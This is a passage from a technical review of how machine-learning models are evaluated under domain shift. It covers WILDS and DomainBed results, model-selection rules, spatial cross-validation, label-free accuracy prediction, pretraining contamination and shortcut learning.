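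Koh and colleagues describe five ways to obtain an in-domain score and argue that it should come from the test domains whenever possible.

| Comparison | Training data for the in-domain score | Test data for the in-domain score | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Test domains | Test domains | Needs as many labeled examples from the test domains as from the training domains |
| Mixed-to-test | Training and test domains | Test domains | One model has to fit both, which may lower the in-domain score |
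| Train-to-train | Training domains | Training domains | Includes differences in difficulty |
| Average | All groups | All groups, averaged | Includes differences in difficulty between the average and worst group |
| Random split | A random part of all the data | Another random part | Includes differences in difficulty |

Test-to-test is the cleanest comparison, but none of the ten official *WILDS* datasets has enough labeled test data for it. The most practical substitute is mixed-to-test. The evaluator moves some test examples into the training set, removes the same number of old ones to keep its size constant, and tests on the remaining test examples. This also checks whether one model can do well in both the training and test settings. Koh and colleagues considered a dataset on where proteins bind to DNA in different types of cell, but they could not train a model that did well on every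 cell type, even with all of them in the training data. A low out-of-domain score on that dataset might therefore reflect a weak model or missing inputs rather than the domain shift.

Train-to-train is the easiest comparison because both scores come from one trained model. It is reasonable when there are many domains and the test domains are chosen at random. With wildlife cameras, for example, neither group should then be much harder than the other. The comparison is less reasonable when the test domains come from another continent.

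### Wheat fields on different continents

The wheat dataset in *WILDS* shows how much the choice of comparison matters. The task is to draw a box around every wheat head in a photo taken from above. A photo's score is the number of correct boxes divided by the total number of correct boxes, false boxes and missed heads. Each domain is a session in which one team photographed one location with one sensor. Koh and colleagues trained a model on 18 sessions in Europe and tested it on 21 sessions in North America and Australia.

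The model scored 77.1% on new photos from the European sessions and 51.2% on photos from the other continents, a train-to-train gap of 25.9 points. But the test photos may be harder for any model, because wheat heads are harder to tell apart where they grow close together.

For the mixed-to-test comparison, Koh and colleagues moved half of the photos from each test session into the training set in place of European ones. The new model scored 63.3% on the remaining half, against 49.6% for the model trained only on European photos. That 13.7-point difference is about half of the full 27.5-point drop on these photos, from 77.1% to 49.6%. The other 13.8 points reflect how much harder these photos are, even for a model trained partly on photos from the same sessions.

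That split is approximate. The mixed model had to learn about all three continents from a training set of the same size, which may have lowered its score. But its training data also included photos of the test fields, taken in the same sessions as the test photos. A model trained on other North American and Australian fields would probably score below 63.3%. The 13.7 points therefore include the effect of unfamiliar sessions as well as unfamiliar continents.

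Individual sessions vary a lot.

| Test session | Mixed training | European training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatoon, Canada | 78.3% | 77.1% | 1.2 points |
| Manhattan, Kansas (third session) | 73.3% | 48.9% | 24.4 points |
| Maricopa, US (second session) | 34.7% | 16.0% | 18.7 points |

The Kansas photos are fairly easy for a model trained on photos like them, so most of the error there comes from the shift. The Maricopa photos have strong contrast and many heads hidden under leaves. They are hard for both models, so more training data from Maricopa would solve only part of the problem.

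### Stop-and-frisk in New York

In another case, changing the training data made almost no difference. Between 2009 and 2012, New York police stopped hundreds of thousands of pedestrians on suspicion of having a weapon. Koh and colleagues, who oppose the policy as discriminatory, used the records to study how a model's performance differs between groups. Their model used 29 facts known before each stop, such as the officer's stated reasons, to predict whether the person had a weapon. They set the threshold so that the model flagged 60% of the people who had weapons, then measured precision, the share of flagged people who had one.

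Precision was 0.362 for white pedestrians, 0.183 for Hispanic pedestrians and 0.135 for Black pedestrians. Koh and colleagues tested whether precision was lowest for Black pedestrians because the model had learned mostly from other groups and transferred badly to them. They trained one model on 155,929 stops of Black pedestrians and another on the same number of stops of all pedestrians. Precision for Black pedestrians was 0.131 with the specialized model and 0.135 with the general one. They did the same for the Bronx, the borough with the lowest precision, and got 0.074 and 0.075.

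These are test-to-test comparisons, and they rule out a shortage of data from the affected groups as the main cause, since Black and Hispanic people made up more than 90% of the stops. Koh and colleagues suggest that the records are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing. The measure may also contribute, because a larger share of flags is false in a group where weapons are rarer, even if the model tells armed people from unarmed people equally well. Among people stopped on this suspicion, Black people were five times less likely than white people to have a weapon.

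Comparing the worst group with the average would have shown a large gap here. The experiment suggests that neither collecting more stops nor giving some groups more weight would have narrowed it much.

### Choosing a model without the test domain

Developers usually try several settings and stop training at different points, so they need validation data to choose between the resulting models. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three sources of validation data in their testbed, *DomainBed*. The last column of the table below gives the average out-of-domain accuracy of ordinary training, which minimizes the average error over the pooled training examples.

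| Validation data | What the choice assumes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New examples from the training domains | Test examples are distributed much like training examples | 67.0% |
| Each training domain in turn | Training and test domains come from one population of domains | 63.8% |
| Examples from the test domain | Developers have labels from the test domain | 68.9% |

Under the leave-one-domain-out rule, developers hold out each training domain in turn, train a model on the others, and score it on the held-out domain. They choose the hyperparameters with the best average score and retrain on all the training domains. They don't use the test domain in any of these steps.

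Choosing settings on the test domain is called an *oracle* rule because it uses information developers would not have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to run a benchmark, but it can show how much a better choice of settings might achieve. They let developers check each method on the test domain only 20 times, and don't let them use those checks to decide when to stop training. With this limit, the result can be too low as well as too high. As an alternative, they suggest adding random noise to each score developers see, a technique from differential privacy that makes repeated checks less informative.

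Validating on unseen domains gave an average score 3.2 points lower than validating on familiar ones. Most of this difference comes from a single dataset, *Colored MNIST*, where accuracy was 34.2% with validation on unseen domains and 52.0% with validation on familiar ones. Over the remaining six datasets, the average difference is only 0.8 points.

Koh and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on *WILDS* and recommend choosing models on separate unseen domains. This did at least as well as validation on the training domains in all six datasets where they could compare the two. The results were the same on three datasets, about one point better on two, and 4.5 points better on the tumor images, where accuracy varies so much between runs that even this difference is uncertain. The two sets of results conflict less than the recommendations do.

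*WILDS* and *DomainBed* also use different procedures. *WILDS* has a fixed group of validation domains, and the final model trains on the same domains as the candidates did. In *DomainBed*, the candidates train on fewer domains than the final model. Four of its datasets have only four domains each, so with one reserved for testing and another for validation, each candidate trains on two domains and the final model trains on three. Settings that suit two domains may not suit three. Koh and colleagues add that domains in *DomainBed* can differ greatly, as cartoons and photos do, so success on one may be weak evidence of success on another.

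A developer with dozens of similar hospitals can probably spare some for validation. If there are only four and they are dissimilar, validating on the training hospitals may be better, although the score won't estimate performance at a new hospital. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend treating the selection rule as part of the training method, so that anyone who reports a method also reports how to choose its settings.

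The rule for choosing a model also affects the gap. On the tumor images, models that Koh and colleagues chose using the training hospitals scored 98.7% in-domain and 65.8% out-of-domain, a gap of 32.9 points. Models they chose using another hospital scored 93.2% and 70.3%, a gap of 22.9 points. Of that ten-point change, 5.5 points came from a lower in-domain score. A gap can therefore shrink because a model does worse on familiar data, which is a good reason to report both scores.

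### The mean, the worst domain and a low percentile

The wheat sessions also show why one summary of many domains may not be enough. These figures are calculated from the scores of the 21 individual sessions.

| Summary of the 21 sessions | Mixed training | European training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 63.3% | 49.6% | 13.7 points |
| 10th percentile | 48.9% | 29.0% | 19.9 points |
| Worst session | 34.7% | 16.0% | 18.7 points |

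The mean measures how well the model does at a typical session. Koh and colleagues average over sessions rather than photos because test sessions range from 14 to 200 photos, and the largest would otherwise dominate. An organization that wants to know its total number of errors should weight domains by how much data each will produce.

The worst score matters when a failure in any one domain is unacceptable, but it tends to fall as evaluators test more domains. If hospital scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 5 points, the worst of five hospitals will average about 74% and the worst of fifty about 69%, even though the model is the same. The worst score is also sensitive to noise in small domains. One Australian wheat session had only eight photos in the mixed-to-test comparison, and most of the photos in that session contain no wheat heads. A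 photo without heads scores either 0% or 100%, so a single false box can change the session's score by more than 12 points.

A low percentile is a compromise between the average and the minimum. In the hospital example, the 10th percentile is about 74% however many hospitals there are, and testing more of them makes the estimate more precise. Koh and colleagues use the 10th percentile for product reviews, which come from many users who each wrote few. They use the worst region for satellite images, which cover only a few large regions. With five hospitals, the 10th percentile is little more than a smoothed minimum, so it is better to list all five scores.

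### The dispute over spatial blocks

Ecologists have long argued about how different the test data should be from the training data. They measure something such as forest biomass at a limited number of places, train a model to predict it from climate and satellite data, and use the model to fill in a map. Nearby places tend to be alike, so if researchers split their measurements at random, most test points may have a training point close by, and the model may look accurate because it has learned local patterns. Linnenbrink and colleagues cite a study of forest biomass in central Africa in which the model explained between 14% and 53% of the variation, depending on the evaluation method.

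Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, recommend holding out whole blocks of data instead of splitting at random. A block can be a region, a period, a group of animals or a branch of an evolutionary tree. In their example, a lizard spread through a chain of islands from a single source. Neighboring islands have similar lizard populations because of this history, and they also have similar climates. A model could therefore use climate to predict where the lizard lives even if climate has no effect on it. A random split would not reveal the mistake, because islands in the test set would have neighbors in the training set.

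Roberts and colleagues found that blocked splits gave error estimates closer to the true error than random splits did in their simulations and case studies. But they also warn that blocking can remove a whole range of conditions from the training data. For example, if the whole northern part of a map is held out, the training data may contain no cold places. The model then has to extrapolate, and the test overstates its error on a map where cold places do have measurements nearby.

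Four years later, *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues, 2021) made this objection its central argument. Wadoux and colleagues treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth, so they could calculate a model's actual error over the whole area. They drew 500 locations from the map, trained a model on them, and checked how close different methods of estimating the error came to the actual one. They repeated this 500 times for each of three ways of choosing locations.

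Random splits gave nearly the right error when the measurement locations were spread evenly or at random, but underestimated it when the locations were clustered. Both kinds of spatial split tested overestimated the error in all three cases. They kept test points about 350 km from training points, while many places on the real map were much closer to a measurement.

Wadoux and colleagues conclude that the only sound method is to take a new random sample of the mapped area and measure the error there. The sample may include places close to the training points, as it should, because the map covers those places too. The equivalent for hospitals is to choose them at random from the population where a model will be used. Their critics agree that this method is best when researchers can afford it, but disagree about what to do with existing data that wasn't collected at random.

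*Nearest neighbour distance matching leave-one-out cross-validation for map validation* (Mila, Mateu and colleagues, 2022) proposed that the test points should be as far from the training points as the places on the map are from the nearest measurement. This accommodates both sides, because the split is close to random for a well-covered map and close to blocks for a map with large empty areas.

### Testing the distance rule

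The test data in a domain shift test should differ from the training data as much as the deployment data will. A hospital that wants to use a model on its own future patients can hold out patients. A company that wants to sell the model to other hospitals should hold out hospitals, and if it wants to sell abroad, it should hold out countries.

Researchers have tested the principle directly for maps. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, measure the mismatch between a split and its purpose with the formula

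W = ∫ | G_test(r) − G_map(r) | dr.

Here G_test(r) is the share of test points with a training point within distance *r*, and G_map(r) is the share of places on the map with a measurement within *r*. If both groups are the same size, W is the average difference between their distances when each list is sorted and matched in order. Suppose four places on a map are 10, 20, 30 and 40 km from the nearest measurement. A random split with test distances of 2, 4, 6 and 8 km has a W of 20 km. A blocked split with distances of 15, 25, 35 and 45 km has a W of 5 km, so it would be the better choice.

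Their method groups the measurements into clusters of various sizes, combines the clusters into test sets and keeps the version with the lowest W, meaning the closest match in distances. To check whether W matters, they simulated a map of the Iberian Peninsula, so that the true accuracy was known, and also evaluated the versions that their method would have rejected. The estimated accuracy differed more from the true accuracy as W increased. The relationship was roughly linear, and W explained at least 60% of the variation in the size of this difference. This is good evidence for matching distances, at least on a simulated map.

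In a 2026 paper, Linnenbrink and colleagues reran the Amazon experiment with two more patterns of measurements. Matched splits gave reliable estimates when the measurements were random, unevenly spread or clustered. When all the measurements came from one region and the map covered another, every method that reused the existing data was too optimistic, including matched and blocked splits. The new region had conditions that were absent from the measurements, so no split could imitate them. The paper recommends limiting accuracy claims to places whose conditions resemble those in the training data, where the estimates were closer to the truth.

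A second limitation is that the principle works only with a distance that predicts how hard a new domain will be. Geographic distance worked for these maps because nearby places usually have similar conditions, but it works poorly for the wheat photos. Three of the test sessions took place at the same site in Mexico within five days, with the same type of sensor and at the same growth stage. The model trained on European photos lost 17.9 points on one, 15.1 on another and only 2.3 on the third. Some of this difference may be chance, since each session supplied only 30 to 39 test photos, but difficulty clearly depends on something important besides location.

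Hospitals have no obvious measure of distance either. Two in the same city may use different scanners, while two in different countries may use the same scanner model. Comparing the images themselves can miss important differences, since the example of the reversed scanner mark shows that the same cue can have opposite meanings at two hospitals with identical distributions of images. Distance is even harder to define for databases and websites. Holding out whole databases tests a system on new tables and columns, but if every database in the collection follows similar design conventions, no held-out database can be as far from the training data as one that follows different conventions.

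## Benchmark experiments across many domains

Researchers have built benchmarks that apply domain shift tests to many tasks at once. Performance drops sharply on some tasks and almost not at all on others. Training methods designed for unseen domains have seldom beaten ordinary training. A model's in-domain score often predicts its out-of-domain score, with some important exceptions. Because newer models are trained on much of the web, it is now hard to say which domains they have not seen.

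### The WILDS datasets

Koh and colleagues chose the ten *WILDS* datasets by three criteria. Standard models had to do substantially worse after the shift, the shift had to matter in a real application, and the training data had to cover several domains so that a method could learn from the differences between them. The table shows the eight datasets that measure how much performance drops on unseen domains. The in-domain scores come from different types of comparison, depending on how much test data each dataset had.

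| Task | Unseen domains | Measure | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumors in tissue images | A hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Classify land use from satellite images | Later years | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Identify animals in photos | Wildlife cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Find wheat heads in photos | Fields on other continents | Detection accuracy | 63.3% | 49.6% |
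| Identify a genetic treatment from images of cells | Experimental batches | Accuracy | 39.8% | 29.9% |
| Complete code | Code repositories | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4% | 67.9% |
| Predict lab results for molecules | Molecular structures | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| Estimate wealth from satellite images | Countries | Correlation, urban or rural, whichever is lower | 0.60 | 0.45 |

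The other two datasets measure how unevenly a model performs. A model that detects toxic comments was right 92.2% of the time on average, but only 56.0% of the time for the worst demographic group, although every group was in its training data. A model that predicts star ratings from product reviews averaged 71.9% accuracy, but only 53.8% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. The test reviewers were not in the training data, but accuracy was about as uneven among reviewers the model had trained on.

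The tumor score is the least stable because accuracy at the test hospital varies widely between training runs. But when Koh and colleagues moved one of that hospital's ten tissue slides, containing about 6% of its test images, into the training set, average accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Most of the original drop therefore seems to come from the shift rather than from images that are hard for any model.

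With the wildlife cameras, the size of the loss depends on the measure. For each species, F1 combines the share of the model's identifications that are right with the share of that species' photos it finds. Macro F1 averages this over all species, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one. Macro F1 fell by 16.0 points on new cameras, while accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. This suggests that the model lost most on rare species, which conservationists most need to monitor. However, macro F1 also depends on which species appear. On another group of unseen cameras, which Koh and colleagues used for validation, macro F1 was higher (37.4) than on the test cameras, but accuracy was lower (62.7%), partly because fewer of the photos were empty.

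The code dataset has 150,000 Python files from public GitHub repositories. The model reads up to 256 tokens of a file, where a token is a word or part of one, and predicts the next token. Koh and colleagues divided most of the repositories at random, with 5,477 for training and 2,471 for the test. Accuracy on the names of classes and methods fell by 7.5 points in new repositories, but accuracy on all tokens fell by only 4.9, from 74.5% to 69.6%. Every Python repository uses the same keywords and punctuation, but many have their own classes and methods, so the right answer may be a name that isn't in the training data. This is a mild structural difference. Because all the files are in Python and the split is random, the results are good evidence about other public Python repositories of that period, but weak evidence about other languages or programming tasks.

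### The datasets that did not qualify

Koh and colleagues also report several datasets that they considered and left out. In one, a model trained on photos taken from cars in New York had to identify which of nine kinds of object, such as buses and traffic lights, appeared in photos from California. Its accuracy was 87.9% on new photos from New York and 86.9% on those from California. Another model, trained on a mixture of day and night photos, scored 87.1% on the same mixture and 89.7% on photos taken outside daylight hours. Other researchers had found larger drops in performance on the same photos when models had to draw boxes around objects or outline them. Koh and colleagues suggest that recognizing a car at night from its tail lights is easier than drawing an accurate box around it.

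Results on product reviews were similarly mixed. A model trained on Amazon reviews from 2000 to 2013 was at most 1.1 points less accurate on reviews from 2014 to 2018 than a model trained on those later years. On Yelp reviews, the largest loss over time was about 3 points. Accuracy sometimes fell more when the type of product changed. A model trained on four categories, including books and electronics, scored 75.2% on clothing reviews, while a model trained on clothing reviews scored 83.0%. For pet supplies, the scores were 76.8% and 78.8%, and for most other categories the loss was smaller or absent. Some of the comparison models had much less training data, so these losses may be underestimates.

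In the same experiment, a model trained on reviews from four categories did slightly better on most unseen categories than one trained on the same number of reviews of books alone. For garden products, for example, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.7%.

Koh and colleagues rejected the protein-binding dataset mentioned earlier even though it did show a performance drop. Average precision for one protein fell from 54.1 to 42.9 on unseen cell types. They left the dataset out partly because training was unstable and some cell types were much harder than others, even for models trained on them.

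*WILDS* only included datasets with a large performance drop, so its ten drops in ten datasets can't be used to estimate how often models fail in new domains. Adding the rejected datasets wouldn't give a fair estimate either, because researchers examined them when they already suspected a problem. Together, the included and rejected datasets support the narrower claim that the loss depends on the combination of task, data and shift. With the same driving photos, performance fell little on one task and more on others. With the same collection of reviews, it fell little when the shift was over time but noticeably when the shift was from other products to clothing.

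### Specialized methods against ordinary training

Many researchers have designed training methods for unseen domains. Ordinary training minimizes the average training loss R(f) of the model *f*, and each of these methods changes that objective.

- *Group DRO* minimizes the loss in whichever training domain is currently worst, max_d R_d(f), where R_d(f) is the loss in domain *d*.
- *CORAL* minimizes R(f) + λ·C(f). The penalty C(f) is large when the model's internal features have different means and covariances in different domains, and λ sets its strength.
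- *IRM*, short for invariant risk minimization, penalizes features for which the best final classifier differs between domains. The aim is to discard cues whose meaning changes.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with eight alternatives, including these three, in *DomainBed*. Its seven image datasets include two made from handwritten digits, one of wildlife photos, and PACS, whose domains are photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. When they chose settings using data from the training domains, the eight alternatives averaged between 65.5% and 67.2% accuracy on unseen domains, compared with 67.0% for ordinary training. No method beat ordinary training's average by more than one percentage point under any of the three rules for choosing settings.

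Ordinary training even beat the best published results at the time on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made the comparison. On PACS, for example, it scored 85.7%, while the previous best was 84.5%. They attribute this to a larger network, more varied alterations of the training images and careful tuning, and they note that some competing methods might improve with the same changes. Their result suggests that some of the reported progress came from comparisons with a weak baseline, but it doesn't refute the earlier methods.

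*WILDS* tested three of the same methods on more realistic shifts. The table gives the in-domain score, then the out-of-domain score, for three of its datasets. The in-domain scores here all come from the training domains, so the cell-image score differs from the one in the earlier table.

| Method | DomainBed average, out-of-domain | Cell images | Code completion | Tumor images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
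| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 35.9% → 29.9% | 75.4% → 67.9% | 93.2% → 70.3% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 34.0% → 28.4% | 70.6% → 65.9% | 95.4% → 59.5% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 9.9% → 8.2% | 67.3% → 64.3% | 91.6% → 64.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 28.1% → 23.0% | 70.8% → 65.9% | 93.7% → 68.4% |

Ordinary training has the best out-of-domain score in all three *WILDS* columns. On code, IRM has a smaller gap than ordinary training (3.0 points versus 7.5), but only because it scores much lower on familiar repositories.

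The specialized methods helped when their assumptions fitted the problem. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on toxic comments from 56.0% to 70.0%. The difficult group was already in the training data, so the method could give it more weight. On *Colored MNIST*, where the link between image and label changes across domains, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training scored 58.5% when labeled examples from the test domain guided the choice of settings. Without those examples, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training scored 52.0%. IRM could find a better model on this dataset, but developers could not identify it without labels from the new domain.

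Five years later, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) still judged in *ODP-Bench* that no algorithm had shown a significant improvement over ordinary training. Much recent work starts with CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions from the web. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing it with the name of each class. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that forcing CLIP's features to be the same in every domain gave worse results than standard fine-tuning. They argue that this discards useful knowledge from pretraining. Their method keeps information about an image's style in the model but discourages the final classifier from using it. They report clear gains over other fine-tuning methods on datasets unlike the training data, and similar results on datasets close to it.

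### When in-domain accuracy predicts out-of-domain accuracy

If specialized methods rarely help, developers might do as well by simply improving the in-domain score. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) supports this for many tasks. When its researchers plotted in-domain accuracy against out-of-domain accuracy, with one point per model, a wide range of models fell close to a straight line:

A_out ≈ a + b·A_in.

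The line can lie far below the diagonal where the two scores are equal, so one score can closely predict the other even when the gap between them is large. Theoretical bounds like the one by Ben-David and colleagues limit how far a model can be from the diagonal, but they allow accuracy to vary widely within that limit. The observed scores fall much closer to a line than these bounds require.

The code completion scores in the table above illustrate this pattern. A line through the scores for IRM and ordinary training has a slope of 0.44. For CORAL, which scored 70.6% in-domain, the line predicts 65.8% out-of-domain, and the actual score was 65.9%. For Group DRO it predicts 65.9%, which matches the actual score. The cell images follow a different line, with a slope of about 0.83. Four training methods are far too few to establish the pattern, but if it holds for code, a model that gains ten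 points on familiar repositories would gain about four on new ones, and the gap between its two scores would widen.

The line also helps in judging claims of robustness. A new method may raise the out-of-domain score simply by producing a better model, which moves its point along the line. If the point lies above the line, the model loses less to the shift than others with the same in-domain score. Koh and colleagues therefore ask developers to report both scores.

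On the tumor images, accuracy at the test hospital did not rise with in-domain accuracy. CORAL had the highest in-domain accuracy of the four methods and the lowest accuracy at the test hospital. The in-domain scores are too close together, and vary too much between runs, to establish a reliable negative relationship, but methods with similar scores at familiar hospitals can differ by more than ten points at a new one. On the protein-binding data, Koh and colleagues found two unseen cell types whose scores were negatively correlated across training runs, so a run that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

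The earlier example of a scanner mark that reverses its meaning shows how a negative slope can arise. In the old hospitals, the mark always matches the diagnosis, and in the new hospital it never does. A clinical sign is right 80% of the time in both. Suppose each model follows the mark on a share *w* of images and the sign on the rest. Its accuracies are

A_in = 0.8 + 0.2w and A_out = 0.8 − 0.8w.

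Eliminating *w* gives A_out = 4 − 4A_in. The models lie exactly on a line with a slope of −4, so each point gained in the old hospitals comes with a loss of four points in the new one. The slope is likely to be positive when models differ mainly in skills that carry over to the new domain, and negative when they differ mainly in how much they rely on a cue that reverses. Nobody can tell which case applies from the in-domain scores alone.

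A plot of rising overall accuracy can also hide a group for which models are getting worse. Suppose one group makes up a tenth of the patients at a new hospital. An old model is right for 60% of that group and 90% of everyone else, and a new one is right for 50% and 95%. Overall accuracy rises from 87% to 90.5%, while accuracy for the group falls by ten points.

In the *WILDS* satellite data, Koh and colleagues found that accuracy differed between regions only when they tested on later years. A developer who checked every region using only images from the training period would have found no failing group. The domain shift test itself therefore needs to include subgroup checks.

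### Predicting performance without labels

A hospital may have thousands of its own images but no diagnoses for them. Several methods try to predict a model's accuracy from such unlabeled data. One, called average thresholded confidence, first measures the model's accuracy on labeled validation data. If the model is right on 80% of those examples, the method finds the confidence level that 80% of them exceed. If 65% of the hospital's images exceed the same level, the predicted accuracy is 65%. Another method measures how often pairs of models agree. In many cases where models' accuracies on the original and new data fall on a line, their rates of agreement fall on a similar one. An evaluator can estimate the agreement line without labels and use it to predict accuracy on the new data.

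Yu and colleagues tested ten such methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' predicted scores and their actual accuracies, and counted a method as effective if the correlation exceeded 0.7. Many earlier studies had compared only models with the same architecture, which is easier.

| Test data | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Effective methods out of 10 |
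|---|---|---|---|
| Small photos with artificial blur, noise and similar damage | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Cell images, new batches | 0.98 | 0.98 | 6 |
| Satellite images, later years | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Wildlife photos, new cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tumor images, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays, worst subgroup | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The methods did best on artificially damaged images, which earlier studies had used most. Agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets and the confidence threshold on 19, so both are useful on many natural shifts too. But ranking the tumor models by agreement roughly reversed their true order at the new hospital, so a hospital that chose a model this way could easily have picked one of the worst.

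Some of the failures depend on how Yu and colleagues read the scores. Meta-distribution energy had a correlation of −0.83 on the artificially damaged photos and −0.89 on the cell images, so reversing its scores would have made it a good predictor there. On the chest X-rays, though, its correlation was +0.54, and reversing the scores would have made it worse. The scores contain information about accuracy, but users would need to know in advance whether to reverse them.

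Three of the datasets test the worst subgroup under a strong misleading association. In one, a model learns to associate blond hair with women and classifies blond men as not blond with high confidence. No method was effective on that dataset, and only one was effective on each of the other two. Yu and colleagues then tried five methods on single categories of PACS images, such as all the dogs, where no such association exists, and most worked well. They conclude that the misleading association plays a key role in the failures, not merely the use of a subgroup.

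This agrees with the limits described earlier. At the hospital where the scanner mark reverses, a model that relies on the mark would be just as confident as before, so the threshold method would predict perfect accuracy when the real accuracy was zero. A high rank correlation also shows only that a method can pick the best of several models, not that the best one is good enough to use.

### Domains that pretraining has already covered

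All these tests assume that the held-out domain is new to the model, which is hard to guarantee when the model has learned from hundreds of millions of web images. The most obvious problem is copies of test images in the training data. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched for copies across seven popular image datasets. They used CLIP to turn each image into a list of numbers, then compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical images. They counted pairs above 0.98 as identical and pairs from 0.95 to 0.98 as nearly identical.

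Every benchmark the researchers examined had images that also appeared in at least one of the large pretraining datasets. Identical copies usually made up less than 3% of a benchmark, near-copies as much as 7%, and the two together as much as 10%. These figures are probably too low, because the 0.95 threshold caught only 16% of the copies that the researchers deliberately altered, for instance by rotating or recoloring them. Both kinds of copy usually raised test scores, but sometimes lowered them when the training and test labels differed.

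OpenAI's own check of CLIP found that up to 21.5% of a test dataset overlapped with the training data, according to Ramos and colleagues. The only datasets without overlap were artificial or were created after OpenAI collected the training data.

Removing the copies would not make a domain unseen, because a model trained on thousands of other sketches would still be familiar with sketches. This problem is older than CLIP. *DomainBed* began its PACS experiments with a network already trained on the photos in ImageNet, a dataset of over a million labeled images. The network scored 97.8% when photos were the held-out domain, compared with 78.0% for cartoons and 79.1% for sketches. Its earlier training on photos may have contributed to the higher score, though photos may also be easier to classify.

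Pretraining on the web makes a large difference. DomainNet, the biggest dataset in *DomainBed*, has six domains, including clip art, paintings and quick drawings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on five domains at a time, and ordinary training averaged 41.2% on the sixth. Son and colleagues report scores for CLIP that average 51.8% over the same six domains, without any training on DomainNet. CLIP has a different architecture, so pretraining may not explain all of the difference. Still, the gain of more than ten points is far larger than any the specialized methods achieved on this dataset. The gain in ability is real, but it can't be attributed to better generalization to unseen domains, because CLIP had probably learned from plenty of clip art and paintings.

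Son and colleagues tried two ways to make the test harder. They first fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets, each scored for how much it differs from ImageNet. CLIP tended to do worse on datasets with higher scores, with a correlation of −0.76. The score averages a measure of unfamiliar images and a measure of unfamiliar class names. Performance had a correlation of only −0.10 with the image measure and −0.61 with the class-name measure. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from new categories rather than a new appearance. New categories change the set of possible answers, which is a structural difference, so this result only partly applies to the sort of shift found between two hospitals.

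They also tried to make CLIP forget DomainNet. They trained it to represent DomainNet images the same way as random noise, while continuing to train it on 595,000 ordinary captioned images to preserve its general ability. They trained a control model on only the ordinary images.

| Test data | Original CLIP | Control | After forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, average of six domains | 51.8% | 51.3% | 42.2% |
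| 33 other datasets, average | 51.1% | 49.7% | 45.5% |

Compared with the control, forgetting lowered scores by 9.2 points on DomainNet and 4.2 points elsewhere, so some of the damage was general. A model trained to confuse drawings with noise may also be worse at drawings than one that had never seen any, so the drop does not measure how much of CLIP's original score came from familiar domains. Retraining without those domains would be a better test, but it is very expensive. Son and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Mayilvahanan and coauthors retrained CLIP on cleaner data and found that its out-of-domain performance fell.

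The *WILDS* and *DomainBed* scores above come from models several years old and much smaller than today's leading ones, so they are baselines, not estimates of current ability. A current model might score far higher, but a high score would be hard to interpret. For example, the code files come from public repositories, an obvious source of training data for coding models. Unless the model's developers could show that they had excluded those repositories, the score would measure how well it completes familiar kinds of code, and possibly code it had memorized. Test data created after training would rule out exact copies, but the model might still have trained on similar data from the same domain.

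## Experiments that trace failures to site-specific cues

The benchmarks in the previous section measure how much performance drops on new domains but rarely identify the cause. A model may have relied on a cue that only worked in its training domains. Several teams have tested for this using chest X-rays, intensive care records and prompts sent to language models.

### What a shortcut is

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the answer in the training domains but not in others. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake news dataset, credits Geirhos and colleagues with formalizing the idea as reliance on decision rules that succeed on benchmark data but fail after a shift. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) adds that the pattern behind a shortcut is real within its own dataset. Earlier researchers had noticed that classifiers trained on RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents,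 often relied heavily on identification codes stamped on the pages. These codes may help classify documents in this collection but would be useless for documents from elsewhere.

A shortcut relies on a real pattern in the training data, so it also works on new examples from the same source. A model that uses one can do well on a random split, unlike a model that has merely memorized its training examples.

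A source can serve as a shortcut if the inputs contain traces of it and the answer is more common in some sources than in others. Datasets that combine separate collections often meet both conditions. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examines a public set of brain scans in which the images with tumors and those without came from different collections. A model that saw only information from the file headers, and no anatomy, could tell the two groups apart with a balanced accuracy of 95.9%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class.)

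### How the experiments work

Researchers can test whether a model uses its source as a shortcut in three steps.

1. Train a separate model to identify the source of each input. If it succeeds, the inputs contain traces of their source.
2. Make the link between source and answer stronger or weaker, keep everything else as constant as possible, and train a new model on each version of the data. If scores on those sources rise with the strength of the link, the models are using the source.
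3. Test every version on another source that the researchers left unaltered. If the gain disappears there, it came from the link and not from a better grasp of the task.

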